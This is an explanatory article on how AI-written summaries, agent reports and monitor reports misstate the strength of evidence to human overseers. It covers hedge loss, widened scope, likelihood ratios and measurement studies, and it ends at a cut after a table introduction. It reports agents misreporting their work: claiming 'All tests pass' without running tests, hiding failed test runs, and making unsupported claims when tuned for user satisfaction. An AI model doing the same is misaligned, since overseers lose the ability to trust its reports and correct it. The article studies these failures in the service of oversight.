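# When model-written summaries mislead human overseers about the strength of evidence

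## What an overseer needs from a summary

Language models now carry out tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, and they often write the summaries that people use to judge that work. An overseer is a person who must judge an AI system's work or claims and can act on that judgment, for example by approving a code change, stopping a process or relying on a research finding. Overseers rarely have time to read the whole source, which is the full material behind a summary, such as a paper, a log, a transcript or a set of files. They read the summary instead, and the model that wrote it (the summarizer) may be the same system they have to judge.

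When a summary leaves out how strong the evidence was, a tentative finding reads like a settled one and a partial check reads like a complete one. An overseer who trusts such a summary may shut down a system that was working properly or approve one that was not.

### Why overseers read condensed accounts

The most obvious reason overseers need summaries is the volume of what agents do. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as search, file access or code execution, and its log, or trajectory, is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions with the reports the agents wrote at the end. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and on average a report referred to about one action in eleven.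 Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. But someone who reads only the report can learn little about what the agent did. A model given only the reports could reconstruct about a fifth of the actions.

Agents also write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a measurement of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with an adult reading speed of about five. Developers often run several agents at once. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper typically ran three sessions side by side, though the researchers had sought out people who work this way.

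*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent, and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked through its reasoning. They talked most about reviewing work after the fact, and much of that review relied on substitutes for the source. Several treated the agent's plan as a fair picture of what it had done, and others took passing tests as proof of correct code. One said of the agent's closing list of changes and reasons, "I can easily eyeball it." Another developer, whose code fed into a larger system, instead read and approved every line.

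The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The tasks were also small, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why nobody watched. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger survey, found more watching. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 57% said they monitored their agent's output and stepped in when needed. That figure is self-reported, and it doesn't show how much of the "output" was the agent's own running commentary. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

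Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on most subscription plans, the company's coding agent would stop asking users to approve each action and have an automated classifier vet the actions instead. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters had inserted, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the gap is very large. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of the individual permission requests. People do push back when they get something of a size they can judge, so a condensed account can be better for oversight than a stream of raw steps, provided it is sound.

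It is hard to tell from a summary alone whether it represents the evidence accurately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. An agent's report on its own work doesn't provide that independent view.

### Who writes the account, and why it matters

The accounts overseers read are mostly research digests, agents' reports, monitoring reports and debate transcripts. Their writers have different reasons to slant the evidence.

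A research digest condenses papers or search results for someone who has a decision to make. The summarizer usually had no part in the research and has no stake in the result, but it does have habits from training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without measurements, that the people who rate model answers during training favor fluent, confident ones and mark down admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to assert. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this. They had a small model, Llama-3-8b, advise customers in a simulated shop, and compared a version tuned for user satisfaction with an untuned one. When the model had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the untuned version claimed that it did 20.9% of the time and the tuned version 84.5%. The researchers' probes of the model's internal probabilities suggested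 that the tuned version represented the facts no less accurately but reported them less faithfully. This is decent evidence that training for user satisfaction can lead a model to make unsupported claims, but weak evidence about how often a current summarizer does so, because the model was old and small and the setting was a simulated shop.

An agent that reports on its own work has a reason to say it finished when users or training reward finished tasks. An overclaim is a statement in such a report that the agent's own trajectory contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file it never opened. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents that claimed completion while parts of the work were missing or broken.

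A monitoring report comes from a model, or a display built around one, that follows another system's trajectory and flags what deserves the overseer's attention. The monitor has no task of its own to misreport as done, but it is under pressure to be brief and to limit its alarms, because an overseer who is alerted to every oddity soon stops reading. Adding detail doesn't always help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but consequential errors in a long display that listed an agent's steps with summaries in between.

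Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The judge may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that grades answers, reports or arguments. A debate transcript also condenses its source, because the debaters, who are each trying to win, choose which parts the judge hears about. The hope is that the opponent will expose whatever a debater overstates, but experiments on this have had mixed results.

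One agent or person may also pass these accounts of the work to the next, which is called a handoff. Anyone who works on it after that may never see the source.

### Strength of evidence

The strength of evidence is how far the source's evidence should move a reader towards a claim. Forensic science has an exact version of the idea, because expert witnesses have to condense laboratory findings for juries. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, tells them to ask how much more probable their observations would be if one proposition were true than if the alternative were. The answer is the likelihood ratio:

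$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A reader who already has some view of the claim updates it by multiplication:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR$$

A ratio above 1 favors the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's mind. The ratio is different from the probability that the claim is true, and the Regulator warns experts against confusing the two. A claim that was very unlikely to begin with can remain unlikely even when there is strong evidence for it.

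To estimate the ratio from a summary, an overseer needs to know what the summarizer or agent actually observed, how easily the same observation could have been made if the claim were false, where nobody looked, and how many separate sources support the claim. Summaries can distort this estimate in at least five ways.

| Misstatement | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "The cache may be causing the crash." | "The cache is causing the crash." |
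| Widened scope | "The filter blocked the attacks we tried in English." | "The filter blocks attacks." |
| Omitted limit on what was checked | "No leaked passwords in the 40 files opened; 260 remain unread." | "The agent found no leaked passwords." |
| Inference presented as observation | "The patch rewrites the line that caused the error." | "The error no longer occurs." |
| One source counted as several | Three websites carry the same news agency's story. | "Three outlets report the outage." |

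A hedge is a word or phrase that limits commitment to a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude". Dropping a hedge causes a certainty shift, a change in how sure a claim sounds between source and summary. Adding a "may" to something the source established causes a shift in the other direction. How often summaries drop hedges varies a good deal with the model and the material. Scope is the set of cases, people, files or conditions that a claim covers, and overgeneralization means stating a finding with a wider scope than the source gives it. A summary can keep every hedge and still overgeneralize. For example, "the filter may block attacks" is cautious but far too broad, because it doesn't specify which attacks.

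An inference stated as an observation is hard to spot because the inference is often reasonable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a report that read "All tests pass," although the log showed that the agent had searched through the test files and never run a test.

Counting one source several times overstates the strength of the evidence. Three independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 2 each combine to a ratio of 8, but three copies of one observation still give a ratio of 2. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this mistake double-counting. Journalists guard against it with the two-source rule, which, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes, counts independent sources rather than publications. For the same reason, people who review clinical trials count each study once, however many papers it produced. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that model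 verifiers, by contrast, give too much credit to several papers from a single trial. A long digest can also create this effect by itself. According to *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), systems that write research reports frequently rely on a few sources and reword them from section to section, so a reader may mistake one repeated finding for several.

Overseers also make this mistake on their own. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when their answers agreed. If both agents relied on the same misleading file, their agreement provided little more evidence than one answer would have.

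### True sentences in a misleading summary

A summary can mislead an overseer even when the source supports everything in it. This support, called faithfulness, is the usual test of a summary's quality. For example, suppose an agent runs a test suite five times without changing the code, and only the fifth run passes. It then reports, "I ran the full test suite. All 212 tests passed. The log of the run is attached." Each sentence is true of the fifth run, but the report leaves out the four failed runs, so the overseer doesn't see the evidence of an intermittent fault.

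Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. The table above has two more examples. The statements that the agent found no leaked passwords and that three outlets reported the outage are both true but misleading.

Checking each sentence against the source will not catch this, because the fault is an omission. Some model judges are even told to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a judge that its authors used in production to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The instructions said that leaving information from the transcript out of the note was not an error and should not be flagged. This is partly reasonable, since a useful summary has to leave things out, but the checker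 needs a way to tell harmful omissions from ordinary ones. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which deals with news headlines and their pictures, offers a test. An omission is misleading if reading the full text would significantly correct, restrict or overturn the impression left by the short version, and harmless if the full text would only add detail. By this test, the report should include the four failed runs but not the names of the 212 tests.

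### A worked example

Suppose a monitoring model reads the logs of a running service and reports to an overseer. Faults are present 10% of the time before anyone looks, which makes the odds 1 to 9. The monitor finds a warning in the log. This warning appears in 40% of services with a fault and in 20% of services without one, so its likelihood ratio is 2, and "possible fault" is a fair description. The overseer should reason as follows:

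$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2 = \frac{2}{9}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{2}{11} \approx 18\%$$

Now the summary reads "fault". The overseer can't see the warning or its record of false alarms, takes the flat word to mean solid evidence, and applies a ratio of 20:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 20 = \frac{20}{9}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{20}{29} \approx 69\%$$

An overseer who shuts a service down whenever a fault is more likely than not will shut this one down because the summary left out the word "possible". Suppose that 100 of 1,000 services have a fault and 40 of those show the warning, while 180 of the 900 healthy services also show it. An overseer who applies a ratio of 20 is assuming that only 18 healthy services show the warning, when 180 do.

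The ratio of 20 is an assumption about one reader. A more suspicious reader might apply a ratio of 5, arrive at 36% and leave the service running. With these starting odds, any ratio above 9 crosses the threshold. But the difference between 2 and 20 is large by professional standards. On the Forensic Science Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio of about 1 to 3 means that the observations do not help to decide between the propositions, while a ratio in the tens means that they are "more probable" under one of them. The Regulator also calls it illogical to work back from a verbal expression to a number, but an overseer who has only the word "fault" has little choice but to try.

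The same thing happens with reassuring news. An agent searches some of a system's logs for signs of tampering and writes "no tampering found in the logs searched". The summary shortens this to "no tampering". Suppose tampering again has a prior probability of 10%, and the search covered enough of the logs to catch 30% of it, with no false alarms. A clean result then has a 70% chance of appearing if someone tampered and is certain if nobody did. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so the probability of tampering falls only from 10% to about 7%. A reader of "no tampering" may picture a search that would have caught 95% of cases, which implies a ratio of 0.05 and a probability of about 0.6%. An overseer who orders a fuller search whenever the risk is above 5% would order one after reading the agent's wording but close the matter after reading the summary.

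Under guidance for forensic experts, "I found none of the material" is a fact, but "None of the material was present" is not necessarily one. This distinction matters more for reassurance than for alarm. An engineer who follows up a mistaken report of a fault will find nothing wrong with the service, but after a mistaken report of no tampering, nobody has a reason to open the rest of the logs.

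## Measuring how many hedges survive a summary

A summary that turns "possible fault" into "fault" can lead an overseer to shut down a healthy service. To find out how often a summarizer makes changes like this, someone has to compare its summaries with their sources, claim by claim. The comparison has four steps:

1. List the claims in the source and note the hedge on each one.
2. Look for each claim in the summary, and count it as omitted if it isn't there.
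3. If it is there, compare how certain it sounds in the two texts.
4. Record the direction of any certainty shift.

The direction of the change matters because a summarizer that makes tentative claims sound firmer needs a different correction from one that adds "may" and "might" to solid findings.

Suppose a radiology report makes four claims, and a model condenses it to "Pneumonia in the right lung and a nodule that is probably benign." The scoring would go like this:

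| Report | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Possible pneumonia in the right lung" | "Pneumonia in the right lung" | Retained, but now a flat assertion |
| "Nodule, likely benign" | "a nodule that is probably benign" | Retained at the same level |
| "Cannot exclude an early rib fracture" | (nothing) | Omitted |
| "No fluid around the lung" | (nothing) | Omitted |

The summary keeps two of the report's four claims, but only one, a quarter of the total, has the right level of certainty. Step 3 takes some judgment. In the claim about the nodule, "likely" became "probably", which means about the same, but a program that searched only for the original word would report a lost hedge.

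### A benchmark built from clinical notes

In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), Du, Lu and Qu applied a version of this procedure to 1,200 clinical documents. Doctors hedge on purpose, and losing a hedge can change a patient's care. If a summary shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia," the patient may go straight to treatment instead of getting another scan.

The researchers took 200 documents of each of six kinds, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports, and gave priority to documents with a wide range of hedges. A rule-based program searched each document for about 90 set phrases, or cues, and paired each cue with the medical condition it applied to. In "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism", for example, the cue is "cannot exclude" and the condition is "pulmonary embolism". The researchers avoided using a language model for this step because they didn't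 want to grade models against labels that a similar model had produced. The program found 9,184 pairs at five levels of certainty:

| Level | Typical cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear" | 467 |
| Only under investigation | "rule out" | 706 |

Three models then worked on the documents. Each wrote a short handoff summary for the next clinician and, as a separate task, a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues scored the results with five metrics. The *target retained rate* is the share of source claims whose medical condition appears in the output at all. The other four are shares of those retained claims:

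- *Uncertainty retained rate*: the claim is at the same level of certainty as in the source.
- *Certainty assertion rate*: the cue has gone, and the claim is now a flat assertion.
- *Partial certainty rate*: the claim sounds more certain than before but stops short of a flat assertion.
- *Over-hedging rate*: the claim sounds less certain than before.

The table gives the results, in percent, when the models had no instruction about hedges. The last column, the product of the first two, is the share of all source claims that came through intact.

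| Model and task | Retained | Same level | Flat assertion | Partly firmer | Over-hedged | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summary | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rewriting | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
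| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewriting | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 18.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, rewriting | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 18.2 |

All three models kept the original level of certainty in less than half of the claims they retained, and they stated about two in five with no hedge. They did worse when rewriting for patients than when summarizing for clinicians, and patients are less able to check the result.

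For Gemini's summaries, the combined figure is:

$$0.500 \times 0.456 \approx 0.23$$

Of every 100 claims the program marked in the source, Gemini's summaries left out 50, turned 19 into flat assertions and kept 23 at the right level of certainty. Many of the 50 omissions may be harmless, but the 19 flat assertions are harder to excuse because they misstate how firmly the source supports the claims.

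### How far to trust these scores

Two of the researchers, who have medical backgrounds, checked 891 of the pairs by hand and found 82% of them correct. A wrong label can make a faithful summary look unfaithful. If every wrong label counted against the model, a perfect summarizer would score only 82%, and Gemini's 45.6% would correspond to about 56% of the correctly labeled claims (45.6 / 82). Label errors could therefore account for some of the measured losses, but not all of them.

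The negated findings are a bigger complication. More than a third of the pairs (3,233 of 9,184) are statements such as "no pneumonia", which contain no hedge. If models preserve these more easily than real hedges, the average overstates how well they preserve hedges. Suppose negations made up 35% of the claims in Gemini's summaries and 80% of them were preserved. The rate for real hedges would then be about 27%, well below the reported 45.6%. Anyone who repeats the exercise should report negations separately.

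Reworded hedges could cause errors in the other direction. Du and colleagues explain how they looked for each medical condition in the output, allowing for synonyms, but they don't explain in the main text or appendices how they judged its level of certainty there. If they reused their list of cues, some faithful sentences would have failed. The list includes "may be" and "may represent" but not "may have", and it includes "no" and "absent" but not a plain "not". "You may have pneumonia" and "You do not have pneumonia" would then both count as flat assertions that the patient has it. A plain-language version for patients should contain sentences like these, so the rewriting scores are the least reliable in the table. In addition, between 8% and 16% of retained claims fall into none of the categories.

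The benchmark is also a poor test of over-hedging. It has no level for conditions that are definitely present, so it contains no plain positive findings that a summarizer might weaken with a "may". The low over-hedging rates are therefore weak evidence about how often models do that.

The main finding that models often drop hedges from clinical text still stands, and other researchers found the same tendency with a different method. But the exact percentages depend on scoring rules that another researcher could reasonably have made stricter or looser. The boundaries between levels are especially unclear, since the full cue list puts "possible" and "could be" under two levels each.

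### Why a similarity score misses lost hedges

Developers often judge summaries with a general similarity score. A common one, BERTScore, uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches every word in one text with the closest word in the other and averages how similar the matched words are. Changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" drops the hedge but removes only one word, so it hardly changes an average taken over a whole document.

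Du and colleagues found BERTScores between 82.0% and 86.5% for every model and task. When they told Gemini to keep hedges, the share of intact claims in its summaries rose from 23% to 39%, but its BERTScore rose only from 84.7% to 86.5%, a difference too small to alert anyone to the missing hedges. Omissions and changes of vocabulary also affect the score, so a low score wouldn't show that hedges were the problem.

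### Counting hedge words

Another quick method is to count hedging words like "may" and "perhaps", and certainty words like "clearly" and "always", before and after summarizing. But the meaning of these words depends on context. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested a word list on interviews with four public commentators. In the interviews with the investor Ray Dalio, the list flagged 547 sentences as highly certain. A language model classified 135 of those sentences as hedged and 88 as neutral, disagreeing with the list on 41% of them.

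The list scored "never absolutely totally confident" as very certain because of "never" and "absolutely". It counted "a certain body" as expressing certainty, and it missed the softening effect of "sort of" in "sort of clear" and of "almost" in "almost everything". These errors also produced a false result. By word count, Dalio's language became much more emphatic in months when he was more negative (a correlation of 0.85), but by the model's scores the correlation was only 0.21 and could have been chance. Chen had no human labels for these sentences, so the 41% measures only how often the list and the model disagreed, though in the printed examples the list was almost certainly wrong.

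Word lists can also count a hedge as lost when the model has only reworded it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied how models compress notes that an agent stores for later use. In a pilot, the scoring program recorded a lost hedge when the model changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation".

Word counts can still show what kind of language disappears. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of", "might" and "I wonder", became rarer in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases", became more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. Words of certainty also became rarer, so the summaries were more formal than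 the speakers rather than simply more assertive. Some of the lost hedges were probably filler, because people say "kind of" out of habit, and counting words can't separate those uses from expressions of doubt.

In the same study, a second model classified each video as medically sound or misleading. It judged one of the 64 misleading videos to be sound when given full transcripts, and 32 when given summaries. Part of this increase came from a shift in its default answer, since with full transcripts it called almost everything misleading, including six of the ten sound videos. But it also became worse at telling the two kinds apart. Lost hedges can't fully explain this result. The summaries also contained less emotional and social language and a larger share of institutional and technical terms, which may have made bad advice look respectable. When a model instead extracted medical sentences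 verbatim, hedge rates did not change significantly, yet the classifier still judged nine misleading videos to be sound. A check of eight transcripts found that the extraction had missed most of the relevant sentences.

### Asking a model to compare certainty

A model judge can read a hedge in its context, but its performance depends heavily on how the question is asked. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, first asked a model to score the certainty of single sentences from 0 to 1. The model often gave a sentence the same score after the researchers had strengthened or weakened it. An older trained classifier had a similar problem. It scored a sentence with "suggested" at 0.997, which left almost no room for a higher score when the wording was changed to "strongly support" (0.999).

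The researchers had more success when they showed the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, both texts and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. The judge didn't know which text was the original. It answered twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers treated contradictory answers as a tie. They then calculated the share of pairs with a shift in either direction:

$$\text{certainty distortion} = \frac{\text{pairs that became more certain} + \text{pairs that became less certain}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

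The researchers checked the judge by having 129 people compare pairs of texts in the same way. People often disagree about certainty, so the researchers measured how well each person's answers matched the average of the others. The judge's correlation with the human average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more human reader, but its rating of any single sentence is not authoritative.

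The judge's error rate also limits what it can measure. In tests on constructed pairs, a version of the judge detected 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it also reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, and in 9 of those it rated the new version as more certain. If a summarizer's measured rate is around 10%, most of that may be judge error.

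Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, split the judge's task into fixed questions about aspects of faithfulness, such as accuracy and attribution. The judge scored a text from 1 to 10 on each question, and a small network trained on human labels turned the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight languages other than English, the method was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a judge that gave a verdict directly. Both figures give equal weight to faithful and unfaithful summaries. On answers written from retrieved documents, the figures were 81.6% and 76.7%.

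Set questions let an overseer see which one a summary failed. But the questions alone were less useful on the second task. When the judge combined its own scores without the trained network, accuracy on the answers fell to 77.2%, hardly better than a direct verdict. The tests also covered faithfulness in general, so they don't show how well set questions would detect a shift in certainty.

Some errors come from the program that scores the judge's replies. Kwon asked a judge to reply in a strict data format. When a note still contained two hedges, the judge listed both, which broke the format, and the program recorded the hedge as lost. The bug counted the clearest successes as failures and more than doubled the apparent difference between the two ways of writing notes that Kwon was comparing. Anyone running such a measurement should read every raw reply that the program could not parse, and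 a sample of the rest.

### Results for stronger models

The models in the clinical benchmark were small or fairly old. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on two single-sentence tasks, rewriting a scientific finding as news and paraphrasing a line from a radiology report. Neither task requires the model to leave anything out. The table shows the percentage of outputs that sounded more or less certain than the original.

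| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

These models still changed the certainty of about half or more of the news items. Larger models did better in only some families. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of news items, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.4 also weakened news findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so an overseer can't assume that every model overstates certainty. The radiology rates are lower and closer to the judge's error rate, so differences between the models there are hard to interpret.

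By the same measure, 23.9% of journalists' news versions of these findings also differed in certainty from the original. The journalists had different aims and more context than the models, so the comparison is rough.

When five mostly smaller models condensed or paraphrased 500 whole research abstracts, between 15% and 25% of the claims that the judge could match had shifted in certainty, and upward shifts were 3 to 11 times as common as downward ones. Nobody has yet checked the matching step against human readers. These rates look much lower than those from the clinical notes, and one likely reason is that Belem and colleagues counted every matched claim, including those with no hedge to lose, whereas the clinical benchmark counted only claims with a cue. When the input was a single scientific sentence that was already uncertain, four of the five models made it sound more certain between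 half and three quarters of the time, which is the more useful figure for an overseer who wants to know what happens to tentative findings.

### What an instruction to keep hedges changes

Du and colleagues repeated their experiment with a longer prompt. It told the models to use only information from the source, to preserve its meaning and level of detail, and "not [to] convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". Scores improved for every model and task, but much more for summaries than for patient versions:

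| Model | Intact in summaries, before and after (%) | Intact in patient versions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 → 42.4 | 11.0 → 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8 → 39.1 | 18.1 → 22.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.7 → 33.3 | 18.2 → 24.1 |

Even in the best case, more than half of the source's claims were missing or at the wrong level. Among the claims that summaries retained, flat assertions fell from about 40% to between 24% and 29%. A one-sentence instruction with this much effect is well worth including, but it's unclear how much of the gain comes from that sentence, because the prompt also asked for the original level of detail, which led the summaries to retain more claims. A model that stays close to the source also tends to copy its phrases, which would raise its score if the scoring relied on the cue list.

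Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time, asking for the meaning to be preserved, then for nothing to be invented, and finally for the degree of certainty to be preserved. With all three in place, the share of outputs that changed the degree of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the tendency to sound more confident. Afterwards, shifts towards more and less certainty were about equally common, but around 40% of outputs still had one. A developer who looked only at the average would think the problem was solved, even though an overseer reading a particular summary would still have a large chance of getting the wrong impression. General requests don't replace an explicit instruction about certainty, and simply asking for accuracy has even made summaries of scientific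 papers worse.

Misunderstanding hedges does not fully explain why the models only partly followed the instruction. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a short extract, defined the five levels and asked where one condition belonged, it answered correctly 78.4% of the time. It was nearly perfect on absent conditions and weakest on possible ones. Recognizing a hedge when asked about it is easier than keeping dozens of them while condensing a document. A second pass might therefore help, with a model comparing the finished summary to the source one claim at a time. Belem and colleagues propose something similar, but neither group tested it.

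### Training models to express uncertainty

Most of the training work instead teaches models to hedge when they are unsure of their own answers. A model that is unsure tends to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, yet it usually states each one flatly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own answers to match how much those answers varied, then trained the model on the result. The model learned to hedge more faithfully without changing the mix of answers it gave. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning.

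Eikema and colleagues tested their method on question answering, and it may not work as well for summaries. A summarizer has to convey the uncertainty of the source, which can be very different from its own. If a radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", the model should still write "possible" even when it is certain what the report says. A summarizer that hedged according to its own confidence might drop the word, or add doubt to a finding the radiologist had established. Training for summaries would need examples in which the output matches the source's level of certainty. Both Du and colleagues and Belem and colleagues suggest this kind of training as future work.

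Instructions alone don't make models good at expressing their own uncertainty either. According to *MetaFaith* (2025), models without a special prompt answered decisively even when they were very unsure. Prompts that asked for hedges helped, though their exact wording made no consistent difference. Even with the best prompt, models put many hedges in the wrong places.

The hedges that models do write also lack a stable meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. A model could use "perhaps" for 80% confidence, for example, as long as it did so consistently. They measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed, then used each hedge's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error for GPT-5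 was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all went with nearly the same confidence and so carried little information. An overseer who learns what a model means by "likely" in one kind of task can't safely apply that to another.

Models have trouble matching their wording to the strength of the evidence even when they are given the numbers. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and had them describe likelihood using one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models also chose from a second list to describe how firm the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their phrases did not reliably become stronger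 as the numbers rose, and they did worse on firmness than on likelihood. Supplying the exact values in place of raw samples did not fix this. If a source contains a probability or an error range, it is safer for the summary to repeat the figure.

### Writing hedges that are harder to drop

Whoever writes the source can also help hedges survive. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms with the same information. One form put the doubt in brackets after the claim, as in "(per sales; unconfirmed)", and the other put the claim's source and certainty on separate labeled lines. A model then compressed each version, along with several unrelated notes, into a very short summary, and a judge that had not seen the original decided whether the claim still seemed uncertain.

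Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries kept the doubt for 30.3% of the labeled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's kept it for 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before running the test on Haiku, and found almost the same difference (15.6 points). Padding the bracketed version with extra words did not help, so length does not explain the difference. Spelling out the doubt in full sentences worked about as well as labeling it, though the data were too noisy to show that the two are equal.

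The evidence comes from short invented notes, models from one company and severe limits on length. With more room, the difference was small. Regardless of these results, labels have the advantage that a simple program can reject any note without a certainty line. Labels worked badly when sources disagreed. In one note, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. Both sources had to fit on a single line, and the bracketed version was better at preserving the dispute. A format with a separate line for each source might solve this, but Kwon did not test one.

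## Checking a digest of scientific research

Besides keeping a study's hedges, a digest should preserve the scope of the finding, including who took part, what the researchers compared and how large the difference was. These details are easy to lose because a sentence without them is shorter and easier to read.

### How a digest widens a finding

Consider this invented abstract:

> We randomly assigned 124 night-shift nurses at two hospitals to work under bright light or usual lighting. Over six weeks, nurses in the bright-light group reported 9% fewer medication errors than the comparison group (95% confidence interval, 1% to 17%). Nurses knew which lighting they had. These results may justify a larger trial.

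The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the real effect could be almost nothing or fairly large. A digest could widen the finding in four steps:

| Change | Digest |
|---|---|
| Past tense becomes present | "In a six-week trial at two hospitals, bright light cuts nurses' reported medication errors by 9%." |
| The study disappears | "Bright light cuts nurses' reported medication errors by 9%." |
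| A measured effect becomes a general statement | "Bright light reduces medication errors." |
| A description becomes a recommendation | "Hospitals should use bright light to reduce medication errors." |

Each version is close to the one before it, but a hospital manager who reads only the last one can't tell that the effect might be as small as 1%, that the nurses reported their own errors, or that the researchers asked only for a larger trial. Linguists call the third version a generic, a statement about a whole category without a quantity word such as "some" or "most".

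### A test of ten models

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, April 2025) measured how often ten models make these changes. The researchers tested the newest model in March 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary ones, such as *Nature* and *Science*.

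Two researchers read each text and coded it as "generalized" if at least one of its claims about results was a generic, a statement in the present tense or a recommendation. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of the texts separately and mostly agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). A summary counted as overgeneralized if it made a broader kind of claim than its source did, and nobody judged whether the broad claims were true.

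The researchers also tried three prompts. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the percentage of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one. A dash means the paper gives no result for that prompt.

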